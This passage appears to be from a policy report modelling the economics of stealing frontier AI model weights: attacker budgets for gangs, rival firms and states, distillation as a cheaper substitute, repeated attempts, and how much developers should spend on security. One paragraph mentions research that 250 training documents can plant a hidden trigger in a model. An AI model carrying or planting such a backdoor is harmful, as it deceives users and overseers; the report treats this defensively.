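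The evidence from 2026 fits the top of the table better than the bottom. Epoch AI judged in April that the gains were not yet game-changing, which suggests a speed-up well below twofold. An indirect test is whether the American leaders are pulling further ahead of developers without their models, as they should be if those models were already making their research several times faster.

In the summer of 2026, however, Jordan Schneider, who runs the ChinaTalk newsletter, put Chinese models five or six months behind, compared with nine to twelve months two months earlier (*The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast). This comparison is weak because it covers only released models, so it would miss a growing lead inside the companies. Distillation also passes some of the leaders' progress on to their followers.

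A model that writes code very quickly may not speed up every part of research. Suppose half of a project's time is spent on work the model can do five times faster, and the other half on waiting for experiments to run. The project then takes 60% as long, a speed-up of about 1.7 times. A thief with few chips would wait longer for its experiments, so it should expect a smaller speed-up than the developer gets.

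However, states make decisions based on what they expect, and a long operation would capture a future model. Dean assumes that by the end of 2027, the best American model will speed up AI research about 1,000 times. A state doesn't have to believe that to start preparing. If it saw a 25% chance that next year's models would give it a fivefold speed-up, and valued each month at $50 million, the expected value would be $300 million. With a 20% chance of getting the model, it could spend up to $60 million on access now, before counting penalties, though it might not spend that much on any model available today.

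### Why a state might pay little

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months, and a large distillation campaign is cheaper than theft, at somewhere between $1 million and $20 million. Foreign entities, mostly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to a White House memorandum of 23 April quoted in CNAS (2026). A state whose companies can do this with little punishment has less reason to risk a break-in to steal models that are on sale.

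China may also want wide adoption of its models, which stolen weights can't provide. Lohn thinks American companies are racing to build the most capable systems at any cost, while China is trying to get good, cheap models to as many users as possible. He warns against assuming that China shares the American fixation on the frontier. Luong (2026) writes in *Two Loops* that most Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which attracts users whose changes improve the models. By March 2026, outside developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. China could not publish a stolen American model this way without revealing the theft.

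China is already winning American companies as customers with this strategy, without stealing any weights. In a September commentary, CNAS (2026) names Airbnb, Coinbase and DoorDash among the businesses that run Chinese models.

China's government might not trust a stolen model. It blocks American AI services, and Lohn reports that by April it had bought none of the chips that the US government had recently allowed it to buy. He cites research showing that 250 documents in a model's training data can plant a hidden trigger. He also cites leaked Anthropic code that includes a routine meant to spoil models that copy Anthropic's product. A government that ran stolen weights in its ministries would have to check them for traps, as the Soviet Union should have checked its faulty computer chips.

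### Chips and political priorities

Nevo calls the computing needed to run stolen weights "negligible", while Ord expects it to be most of a thief's costs. Both can be right, because an intelligence agency would need far less computing than a government that wanted to supply a whole economy. At RAND's price of half a cent per thousand tokens, running the model for 10,000 officials who each used 100,000 tokens on 250 working days a year would cost only $1.25 million a year.

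Schneider says that a country can steal weights, but that computing power will matter more to its economy in the long run. He estimates that the rest of the world has 10 to 12 times as much computing power as China, and expects roughly that ratio to last for the next five years. If he is right, a Chinese government with $1 billion to spend on economic growth should buy chips, or build factories that make them, before it pays for a theft.

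The disagreement about China's aims is harder to settle, because aims can change quickly. Schneider describes Beijing's attitude to AI from 2018 to 2025 as benign neglect, when officials worried mainly about models' output on political subjects. In 2026 the Politburo held a study session on advanced AI, and Xi Jinping gave a speech that praised openness but also asked for safe and controllable technology. Schneider thinks China's leaders still regard AI as a normal technology.

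Schneider also thinks Beijing's view could change suddenly, as Washington's did. The Trump administration showed little interest in AI safety until Anthropic's Mythos demonstrated its hacking ability in April 2026. The administration then began restricting who could use the strongest models. Schneider says that even someone reading every White House email beforehand would have seen no sign of the change. A similar shock in Beijing could raise the value of a stolen model several times over in a few weeks, so any estimate of China's willingness to pay depends on current evidence about its leaders' views.

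### A billion dollars beside other spending

American companies are spending roughly $700 billion on AI facilities this year, according to CNAS's September commentary, or $1 billion about every half day. Any large government that considered AI as important as these companies do could afford to spend $1 billion on stealing frontier weights.

Governments' own spending on AI can be much smaller. Schneider estimates that CAISI, the American body that tests models, has an annual budget of about $10 million, and that its British counterpart has about $50 million. The American figure equals RAND's limit for a single OC4 operation. These are spoken estimates and cover only testing, but they show that a government can call a technology vital and still spend little on it.

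A sum of $1 billion is also large compared with the budgets of some Chinese developers. MiniMax and Z.ai together reported spending about $357 million on research computing in the accounts they had to publish, so $1 billion would pay for nearly three more years at that rate. It would also buy about 33,000 H100 chips at $30,000 each. Running at 35% of their peak speed, those chips could repeat Grok 4's final training run in about 16 months, and the buyer would still own them afterwards. This estimate excludes the cost of buildings, networks and electricity, and assumes the buyer can get the chips.

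Chinese companies have already smuggled billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Lohn. This shows a willingness to spend on computing power at the scale of RAND's top tier, although the money came from companies rather than the state and was spread over many purchases. There is no comparable evidence for weights, but a secret theft would leave fewer traces than a shipment of chips, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove that China values weights less.

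Of the known espionage operations, only Project Azorian clearly cost more than $1 billion in today's money. Because it ran over budget, it is weak evidence that a government would approve that much at the outset.

### Why "could spend" becomes "would spend"

RAND's tiers help developers choose defences, so they describe how capable an attacker might be, not whether it wants the weights. The table's dollar figures for each kind of attacker are easy to quote without that context, and readers can then mistake "up to $1 billion" for the value states place on weights.

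The misreading also produces a circular estimate of value. Suppose an analyst assumes that a state would spend $1 billion for a 50% chance of stealing the weights. By the break-even rule, the weights must be worth at least $2 billion to that state. The analyst may then cite the $2 billion as evidence that the state would spend $1 billion, although nobody has estimated what the state would do with the model.

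Reading the $1 billion as a likely budget can also lead a developer to neglect attacks that cost $10 million or less. Its managers may believe that only a billion-dollar operation could succeed and doubt that anyone would pay for one, but a state unwilling to spend that much on a model might still spend $5 million on an insider.

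## Working out a budget for three attackers

A developer can judge which attackers are likely to attempt a theft by estimating a separate budget for each one, which RAND's tiers don't do. The table uses the break-even rule to estimate budgets for three attackers. The probabilities are illustrative because there is no confirmed theft of frontier weights to calibrate them against.

| | Criminal group | Rival firm | State |
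|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the weights (V) | $100 million | $330 million | $330 million |
| Chance of success (p) | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| Expected gain (p × V) | $1 million | $33 million | $99 million |
| Expected penalty (q × L) | Not yet counted | $150 million | $50 million |
| Budget | $1 million before risk | None (−$117 million) | $49 million |

### The criminal group

Banerjee guessed that another state might pay $100 million for the file. At a 1% chance of success, the gang could spend up to $1 million, the ceiling of OC3, RAND's tier for crime syndicates. If its members also face a 5% chance of a prison term that they would pay $10 million to avoid, the budget falls to $500,000.

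An attacker without a government buyer has almost no budget. Vedomosti's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026) describes a study of WormGPT, a service that sold "hacker AI" to criminals. The researchers found that it ran on Mistral-7B, a small free model, and that only about 200 of its more than 4,000 accounts were paying users. Premium subscriptions to such services cost $200 to $350 a month. Two hundred customers paying $350 would bring in $280,000 over a four-month lead, so a 1% chance of earning that sum is worth $2,800. A frontier model would attract more customers than a repackaged free one, but it would have to bring in several hundred times as much revenue to match the $100 million.

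The 1% may also be too low. In April 2025 Dean expected that, until 2026, leading American start-ups would lack the level of security that stops 95% of OC3 attempts. By his definition, a full OC3 operation against them would have had more than a 5% chance of success. If the weights sold for $100 million, a $1 million operation would bring in at least $5 million on average, and gangs should have been attacking constantly. Thirty independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, would have a 79% chance of succeeding at least once, yet no sale of frontier weights is publicly known. The assumed resale price or chance of success is probably too high, or gangs can't reach the buyers.

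### The rival firm

The $330 million is the cost of rebuilding Grok 4 six months after its release, if rebuilding gets six times cheaper each year. The six months allow for the time the firm needs to steal the model and get it running. The $500 million penalty is close to the combined $407 million judgment and $50 million fine that Hytera faced. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019), which models a rival firm as the attacker, includes regulators' sanctions, legal costs and the loss of customers and reputation in the attacker's cost of being detected.

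A 30% chance of losing $500 million costs the firm $150 million on average, against an expected gain of $33 million, so it should not attempt the theft even if the operation is free. A free operation would break even if the chance of punishment fell to 6.6%, the penalty fell to $110 million, or the chance of success rose to 45%.

A firm with little to lose abroad faces a smaller penalty. If its only penalty is a delay worth $60 million, as in the Moonshot example, the expected penalty is $18 million and the budget is $15 million, which is more than RAND allows for a whole OC4 operation. Two firms that value the weights equally can therefore reach opposite decisions.

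### The state

A state with a 30% chance of success expects to gain $99 million. Subtracting $50 million for expected risk, equivalent to a 25% chance of losing $200 million, leaves a budget of about $49 million. That is nearly the cost of five OC4 operations, or about a twentieth of the OC5 ceiling.

At the same odds and risk, a $1 billion operation pays off only if the weights are worth at least ($1 billion + $50 million) ÷ 0.3, or $3.5 billion. That is more than ten times the value in the table, and that value would have to come from something other than savings on training.

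- Strategic value could supply it if a six-month lead were worth $583 million a month to the state.
- Lasting access could supply it at a lower monthly value. A year of copying each new model gave the rival firm in the earlier example 16 months of lead, and a state that got the same would need to value each month at $219 million.
- Recipes could supply the missing $3.2 billion if they cut computing costs by 20% for three years and the state's developers would otherwise spend about $5.3 billion a year. That is roughly what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, and far beyond the two Chinese developers that have published their accounts.

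A state could combine these sources, provided it did not count the same months of lead twice.

### Which inputs matter most

The budget is the difference between two larger numbers, so a modest error in either can change it a great deal.

| Change to the inputs | Criminal group, before risk | Rival firm | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | −$117 million | $49 million |
| Value or chance of success doubles | $2 million | −$84 million | $148 million |
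| Value or chance of success halves | $0.5 million | −$134 million | About zero |
| Expected penalty doubles | | −$267 million | −$1 million |
| Expected penalty halves | | −$42 million | $74 million |

Value and chance of success share a row because the rule multiplies them, so doubling either one has the same effect, which is to triple the state's budget. The rival firm's penalty is so large that no single change in the table makes the theft worthwhile.

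Some inputs are also much less certain than others. If the state's copy is worth between $100 million and $800 million, its budget ranges from −$20 million to $190 million. If its chance of success is between 5% and 60%, the budget ranges from −$34 million to $148 million. Raising the expected penalty from $10 million to $100 million lowers the budget from $89 million to −$1 million. An analyst with limited time should first refine the estimates of V and p for a state, and of q and L for a firm that sells abroad.

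RAND's feasibility scores can't supply the missing estimate of p. They rate single techniques, mostly against an average technology company with ordinary defences. RAND counts a technique as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, but a complete theft from a frontier developer needs several such steps.

An attacker's budget also falls if it doubts that the stolen assets are authentic and useful. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026), a paper on deceiving attackers with false assets, multiplies the assets' value to the attacker by how authentic and useful the attacker believes they are. If the state thinks there is a 20% chance that the stolen weights are fake or sabotaged, its expected gain falls from $99 million to $79 million and its budget from $49 million to $29 million.

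### After the cheapest substitute

The $330 million is already the cost of one substitute, building an equal model, but other substitutes are cheaper. The table replaces each value with the cost of the cheapest substitute and recalculates. It uses $20 million for distillation, the top of the range for a large campaign.

| Attacker | Cheapest substitute | Value after the cap | Budget after the cap |
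|---|---|---|---|
| Gang selling the file | The buyer distils the model itself | $20 million | $200,000 before risk |
| Gang of ten using the model | Stolen subscriptions | $7,200 a year | $72 before risk |
| Rival firm | Distillation | $20 million | −$148 million |
| State, model on public sale | Distillation | $20 million | −$44 million |
| State, model not on sale | Building its own | $330 million | $49 million |

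Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), citing Google's threat researchers, gives a price for stolen subscriptions: a service called Jet Night charges about $60 a month for what it claims is unlimited use of the most advanced models. One of its suppliers ran up nearly $1 million in charges on a victim's account in under eight hours. IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reports that such access is sold at discounts of up to 97% and that sellers replace banned accounts for free.

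A gang that can wait for open-weight models to catch up needn't pay even that. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* reports the WormGPT researchers' estimate that open-weight models match closed ones at hacking after 5 to 13 months, a longer lag than AISI measured. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) notes that Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after announcing the model, which independent measures place within one generation of the American frontier.

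The full cap sets too low a budget for an attacker who needs the best model, because distillation copies only part of that model's ability. In the earlier example, a rival firm that could distil a weaker model should have paid 60% of what the stolen weights were worth to it. Sixty percent of $330 million is $198 million, which gives the state a budget of about $9 million, just inside OC4. The state's $49 million budget therefore applies only to a model it can't query, such as one the developer is using privately.

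Distillation is also cheaper for a country than for one company, because a single campaign can serve a whole industry. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model's abilities into its own model, others can distil freely from that model.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker that fails can try again. If each attempt has an independent chance s of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

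chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) uses this formula to find how many attempts a rational attacker should plan. The formula is adapted from a Cold War model of weapons deployment that RAND posed around 1951. An extra attempt matters only if all the others fail, so each one adds less value than the one before, and the attacker should stop adding attempts when the next would be worth less than it costs. The table applies the formula to weights worth $330 million and attempts costing $10 million each, without penalties.

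| Chance per attempt | Best number of attempts | Total cost | Chance of at least one success | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | $0 | 0% | $0 |
| 5% | 10 | $100 million | 40% | $32 million |
| 8% | 12 | $120 million | 63% | $89 million |
| 30% | 7 | $70 million | 92% | $233 million |

The attacker plans to spend most against a moderately good defence, because an easy target needs few attempts and a very hard one isn't worth attempting. Ebel and Mitra prove that the best total spending never exceeds about 37% of the gain, however strong or weak the defence, which is $121 million for these weights. An attacker with the same 63% chance of success would break even by spending $209 million.

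Their model has no penalty for being caught, but an expected penalty can be added to the cost of each attempt. If that penalty is $3 million, the best number of attempts at a 5% chance falls from ten to five.

Attempts can be close to independent when they use different routes. According to UNN, the first Fireworks AI break-in used the company's internal credentials, and the second came through a cloud provider that hosts its servers. Fixing the first route would not have closed the second, though nobody has shown that the same people carried out both break-ins.

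A small gang can also go broke on attacks that are profitable on average. *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021) treats each attack as a bet that costs $4,200 and pays $170,404, which is worth making if the chance of success is above 2.5%. At 3%, a gang with $42,000 can afford ten attacks, and there is a 74% chance that all of them fail. A gang that spent its only $1 million on the 1% chance of stealing frontier weights would have a 99% chance of losing everything.

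### One tool, several targets

A way into one company's systems may also work at others that use the same software. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, worked out what such a tool is worth to a thief who attacks one victim after another until somebody discovers it:

value of the tool = (chance of success × loot − chance of punishment × penalty) ÷ chance that each use exposes the tool

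The state expects to gain $49 million from each use, after penalties. If each use has a 25% chance of exposing the tool, the tool is worth $196 million with an endless supply of equal targets, or $134 million with only four. The state should subtract the running cost of every operation, but the cost of developing the tool only once. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017) separates the criminal's costs in the same way. A tool that cost $60 million to develop would lose money if there were one target but make money if there were four.

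Frontier models are poor targets for this kind of reuse because they resemble one another. If the second company's model adds half as much value for a state that already has the first, the expected gain is $49.5 million against $50 million of risk, so a second theft isn't worth trying. Reuse may make more sense for stealing recipes, since companies can have different methods, or for attacking unrelated targets or a supplier like Fireworks, which serves more than 10,000 customers.

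Developers can lower the tool's value by telling each other about break-ins. If sharing raises the chance of exposure from 25% to 50% per use, the tool's value against an endless supply of targets falls by half, to $98 million. A thief can respond by attacking every target at once, before anyone can fix the flaw, but then a single alarm may leave it with nothing.

### Several attackers after the same model

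Economists often describe rivals competing for one prize with a formula named after Gordon Tullock, which *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) recommends for cybersecurity investment:

attacker's share of the prize = its spending ÷ everyone's spending

Two equal attackers competing for a $330 million prize would each spend a quarter of its value, or $82.5 million, before another dollar stopped being worthwhile. Five equal attackers would spend $53 million each, or 80% of the prize in total. Total spending also depends on the rules of the contest. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) finds that five to ten rivals who move one after another together spend nearly the full value of the prize, and *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) notes that rivals together spend its full value in an all-pay auction, where the highest bidder wins and everyone pays.

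These results fit an asset that only one attacker can have, but several attackers can hold copies of the same weights. The contest formula therefore applies only to the part of the value that depends on being first, such as a lead over another state.

Other attackers mostly lower the value of a theft. If two gangs hold the same file, each can undercut the other at no cost, and the $100 million price could collapse. If activists published the file, anyone could get it for free. A clumsy attack can also make a careful one less likely to succeed by prompting the developer to tighten its security. If the gang's failed attempt cut the state's chance of success from 30% to 15%, the state's budget would fall from $49 million to about zero.

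### Errors to look for in someone else's estimate

The worked budgets show how far five common errors can distort an estimate.

| Error | Example | Effect on the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Using the owner's cost as the thief's value | Valuing the gang's copy at $800 million, the cost of training the model | $8 million, not $1 million |
| Reading capacity as intention | Assuming that a state will spend $1 billion because it can | 20 times the state's $49 million |
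| Using one value for all attackers | Giving the gang the state's $330 million | $3.3 million, not $1 million |
| Leaving out the discount for time | Giving the state the $800 million release-day value | $190 million, not $49 million |
| Using total cost where marginal cost applies | Charging a $100 million hacking unit to one $1 million operation | A profitable theft looks like a loss |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes close to making two of these mistakes in one passage. It says closed models are attractive to everyone from amateur hackers to states because they cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and are more capable than open ones. Greater capability is a sound reason, but an amateur who steals a model doesn't gain what it cost to develop. The passage gives no budget, so it would mislead only a reader who based one on it.

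Academic models separate the two sides' values more carefully. *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Attack and Defence in Cybersecurity* (2025) has separate terms for the defender's loss and the attacker's benefit, and for penalties after success and after failure. But it assumes that a successful attack is always worth more than it costs, which an estimate of V has to establish. *Make the Adversary Spend More* describes an asset's value as low to opportunists but "effectively unbounded" to a mission-driven attacker. If V is unlimited, the rule allows any budget at any odds of success. Even a determined government has other uses for its money, so an analyst should use a finite number instead.

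Claims about time need the same treatment. *AI Security Priorities* refers to "potentially years" of lost advantage. At $50 million a month, two years would be worth $1.2 billion, while the measured lag of three to seven months would be worth $150 million to $350 million.

Some of these errors offset each other, so two of them together can produce a plausible answer. An analyst who forgets the discount for time gives the state a $190 million budget. If the analyst also charges the whole $101 million to the operation, the theft still appears to pay, which happens to be correct. The mistakes would show up only if the state considered stealing a cheaper model, or if a newcomer without a hacking unit considered the same theft.

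## The developer's loss and the cost to everyone else

The state in the worked example could spend up to $49 million on stealing a model. A developer deciding how much to spend on preventing the theft would look at its private loss, meaning the company's own losses from the theft. The social cost is the harm to everyone, including the developer. It can be much larger than the private loss, because a theft that loses the developer no sales may still give a hostile army a dangerous model.

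### What the developer would lose

The most direct loss is profit from customers who switch to the stolen copy:

lost profit = monthly revenue × share of revenue at risk × share of those customers who switch × profit margin × months of exposure

This example uses invented numbers on the scale of the largest developers. Suppose a developer earns $5 billion a month and spends half of it running its models. A rival firm starts selling a stolen copy. Customers willing to buy from that firm provide 10% of the developer's revenue, and a fifth of them switch. The developer loses $100 million in sales, and therefore $50 million in profit, each month. The losses end when the developer releases a better model or a free equivalent appears. If that takes four months, the developer loses $200 million in profit.

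Publishing the weights would do more damage, because any hosting company could then offer the model. If 60% of revenue were at risk and a quarter of those customers switched, the developer would lose $1.5 billion in profit over four months. It might also have to cut prices to keep the remaining customers. A 10% cut on the remaining $4.25 billion of monthly sales would reduce profit by $425 million a month, because the model would cost as much to run as before. These figures are probably high, since large companies would hesitate to use a service that runs stolen software.

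Some customers might also leave because they fear that the same intruders could reach their files, even though the weights contain none. If 1% of customers left for a year, the developer would lose $300 million in profit. The table also includes $100 million for investigators, lawyers and new systems.

| Loss to the developer | Secret use, never discovered | Rival sells a copy | Thief publishes the weights |
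|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who switch to the copy | $0 | $200 million | $1.5 billion |
| Price cuts to keep the others | $0 | $0 | $1.7 billion |
| Customers who leave over security | $0 | $300 million | $300 million |
| Investigation, lawyers, new systems | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Total | $0 | $600 million | $3.6 billion |

Losing training recipes as well would lengthen the exposure, because the thief could use them to keep up with later models.

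### Leaks and share prices

Two leaks did their developers little visible harm. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online, about a week after Meta had begun sharing them with approved researchers. Meta did not sell access to LLaMA, so it had no sales to lose, though two US senators wrote to its chief executive about the risk of misuse. In July it released the next version, Llama 2, free for most commercial uses. In January 2024 an employee of a Mistral customer leaked an older Mistral model. By June investors valued Mistral at about €6 billion, roughly three times its December 2023 valuation.

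These cases are weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, which earn their money by selling access to models that nobody else has, while Meta and Mistral were already giving some models away. With no revenue at risk, the formula also gives a loss of zero, so the leaks are consistent with it but don't test it.

Like the White House economists, Katherine Campbell and three colleagues inferred losses from share prices. Their 2003 event study found that prices fell significantly after breaches that exposed confidential information, but not after other breaches. A stolen model is confidential information, although investors in that study were mostly reacting to much smaller secrets.

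For a developer worth $1 trillion, a 1% fall would be $10 billion, nearly three times the largest total in the table. Investors might expect further thefts, new regulation or a lasting loss of the company's lead, none of which the table includes. But shares in AI companies often move by more than 1% on an ordinary day, so the effect of a single theft would be hard to separate from that of other news. Average breach costs are even less useful, because they mostly reflect companies with no asset comparable to a frontier model. IBM put the worldwide average for 2024 at nearly $5 million per breach, as cited in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025).

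### What other people could lose

Criminals could use a stolen model for hacking and fraud, but only the harm beyond what free models already allow counts as a cost of the theft. White House economists estimated that malicious cyber activity did $57 billion to $109 billion of damage in 2016. If a stolen model increased damage on that scale by 5% for four months, the extra cost would be roughly $1 billion to $2 billion.

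A small chance of disaster can matter more than all the ordinary crime that a theft leads to. If a theft carried a 1% chance of an event costing $1.6 trillion, such as a large attack with a biological weapon, that risk would add $16 billion to the expected cost. Nobody has measured the 1%, so the $16 billion is also a guess.

Military advantage is harder to price. The developer's own country might have to spend money to restore its lead, or accept more risk in a crisis. The rival state's gain isn't a measure of that loss.

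A theft could also make AI development more dangerous by reducing the leading developer's advantage. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), argues that companies racing each other may treat security as a costly constraint and cut corners, and cites former employees who described a lax approach at leading developers. A company that learned a rival had its best model might shorten its safety tests to get ahead again, but no known theft has tested this.

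### The Gordon and Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend to protect information, counting only its own losses:

net benefit = (v − S) × L − z

Here z is the extra amount the company spends on security. This spending lowers the probability that an attack succeeds from v to S, which depends on z. L, the potential loss, is the damage from a breach multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks. The company should keep spending until another dollar reduces its expected loss by only a dollar.

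Their best-known result is that, for the two broad families of S they examined, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of vL, the loss the company should expect if it spends nothing extra.

The 37% comes from the way returns diminish. Suppose every extra dollar removes the same proportion of whatever risk remains. The best spending, as a share of the expected loss, is then:

share = ln(k) ÷ k

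where k is the expected loss multiplied by the proportion that each dollar removes. If k is 1 or less, security isn't worth buying. If k is very large, a small share of the loss buys nearly all the protection available. The share peaks at 37% when k is 2.72. Ebel and Mitra note that two mathematicians, Baryshnikov and Lelarge, independently proved that the limit also holds if each dollar removes a smaller proportion of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

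Many companies should spend much less than 37% of their expected loss. In one of Gordon and Loeb's cases, the limit is 25%. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) applies the model to an imaginary appliance maker. The most it justifies spending is $4 million, to protect information with expected losses of $20 million to $60 million.

Under the model, it also isn't always best to spend the most on whatever is easiest to steal. In another of Gordon and Loeb's examples, a $400,000 potential loss justifies extra spending only if the chance of a breach is between about 10% and 70%. Above 70%, protection costs more than it saves. A developer that considered only its own losses and thought a leading state was almost certain to get in could reasonably decide not to try to stop it.

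### Where the 37% limit fails

Gordon and Loeb assume that the company already has some security and can improve it a little at a time. Protection against a strong state can't be added so gradually. For this, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list isolated buildings with shielding against leaking signals, government-standard vetting of staff and limits on researchers' travel. A building that is only half shielded may protect nothing, so the company may have to pay for all of the shielding before it gets any benefit. If there are fixed costs like this, the best amount to spend can exceed 37% of the expected loss, and some companies will find it best to spend nothing.

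Like the attacker's break-even rule, the model is based only on average outcomes. Gordon and Loeb accept that this is unrealistic when the loss could be catastrophic, and that a cautious company should spend more. They say the model is not meant for national assets or catastrophic losses, and frontier weights may be both. An analyst who uses 37% as a ceiling on spending to protect them is applying the model outside its stated limits.

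Their model covers a single moment. Callegaro and colleagues instead let security lose value over time and let each attack temporarily make another more likely. In their simulations, a company that raises its spending after an attack does better than one that follows a fixed plan. A failed break-in could therefore be a reason for an AI developer to spend more on security immediately.

### An example with losses to others

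*Investing in Cybersecurity* summarises a later version of the model, in which Gordon and several colleagues added everyone else's loss to the company's own. The 37% limit then applies to the total.

Suppose the developer would lose $2 billion from a theft and other people would lose $18 billion, made up of $2 billion from extra hacking and $16 billion from the small chance of disaster. Without more security, there is a 10% chance that somebody tries and succeeds. Spending $50 million halves that chance, spending $100 million cuts it to a third, and spending $150 million cuts it to a quarter. This follows one of Gordon and Loeb's formulas:

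remaining chance = 10% ÷ (1 + spending ÷ $50 million)

| Extra spending on security | Chance of theft | Developer's expected cost | Everyone's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $200 million | $2 billion |
| $50 million | 5% | $150 million | $1.05 billion |
| $266 million | 1.6% | $298 million | $582 million |

Both cost columns include the spending itself. The developer's cost is lowest when it spends $50 million, a quarter of its expected loss. The combined cost to everyone is lowest when the developer spends $266 million. That is more than the $200 million the developer expects to lose, so no company would spend that much if it counted only its own losses.

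A fixed cost widens the gap. Suppose the developer must first spend $100 million on a secure building that reduces the risk only in combination with the other measures. Before paying for the building, the most the developer could save is $50 million, so it would spend nothing. Everyone together would save about $1.4 billion, also before paying for the building.

Competition has a similar effect. If every dollar spent on security also cost the developer a dollar in slower research, its best security budget would fall from $50 million to $21 million. Some of the advantage it lost would pass to its rivals, so the cost to everyone would be smaller than the cost to the developer.

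RAND reached a similar conclusion in 2024 without a formula. It wrote that if AI systems become much more capable within a few years, sufficient security will need far more investment than developers seemed likely to make by default. Fourteen of the 32 experts it interviewed were senior staff at frontier AI companies, so the view didn't come only from outsiders, although not all of them endorsed every conclusion. RAND didn't say how much more money was needed, and developers may have raised their spending since then.

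### If wider access helps people

A stolen model can also benefit people who had nothing to do with the theft. Within weeks of the LLaMA leak, hobbyists were running the model on their laptops and adapting it for free. The price cuts in the earlier example would cost the developer $1.7 billion, but its customers would save the same amount, so that part of the developer's loss isn't a cost to society.

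Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the spread of broad improvements in AI usually hurts the company that made them, but that its net effect on society is "highly contested". They are discussing training methods rather than weights. They expect the effect on society to depend on the ability in question. Better medical reasoning, for example, is very different from help with making weapons. The effect may also change as models become more capable.

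The argument for wider access is strongest when the thief publishes the weights of a fairly safe model, and weak when an army keeps the copy to itself, since nobody else gets to use it. The benefits of publication may be temporary if companies respond by investing less in new models or keeping them more secret. A developer can also test a model before sharing it, whereas a thief can publish it before that testing is done.

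The table applies the same formula to four views of how a theft affects other people. The last column shows the total gain to everyone if the developer spends the amount that is best overall instead of the $50 million it would choose for itself.

| Effect on others | Net loss to others | Best spending for everyone | Gain over spending $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider access helps overall | −$1 billion | $21 million | $9 million |
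| More hacking | $2 billion | $91 million | $17 million |
| More hacking, 1% chance of disaster | $18 billion | $266 million | $467 million |
| More hacking, 10% chance of disaster | $162 billion | $856 million | $6.5 billion |

If wider access benefits others enough, a developer protecting its profits spends too much on security. If theft could cause a disaster, making that disaster ten times as likely raises the best level of spending only about threefold, because each extra dollar buys less protection. An analyst therefore needs only a rough figure for the harm to others, but has to know whether a disaster is possible.

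### How the gap affects the remedy

The last column shows the most it is worth spending on rules or subsidies to close the gap. If the only harm to others is more hacking, rules that cost the government and industry more than $17 million would do more harm than good. With a 1% chance of disaster, the limit is $467 million.

Mitch and colleagues compare four approaches, from government-enforced security standards to voluntary cooperation. They likewise argue that the choice should depend on how dangerous policymakers think AI could become. Enforced standards would give the most protection but burden developers the most. Strict rules could also shut out small companies or help foreign rivals that don't have to follow them. But if all the main competitors had to meet the same standard, none would fall behind the others by obeying it, so slower research would do each of them much less harm.

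Making developers pay for other people's losses would also raise their spending on security, but a company can't pay out more than it is worth. A developer worth $1 trillion would count a 1% chance of a $1.6 trillion disaster as an expected loss of $10 billion instead of $16 billion, and would spend about $215 million instead of $266 million. It would spend even less if it expected some thefts to stay secret.

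Public money could cover the difference directly. In the example, spending $266 million leaves the developer $148 million worse off than spending $50 million, so a grant of $148 million would make it willing to spend the larger amount. But money alone may not be enough against the strongest states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think developers might be unable to take some of the necessary measures without government help.
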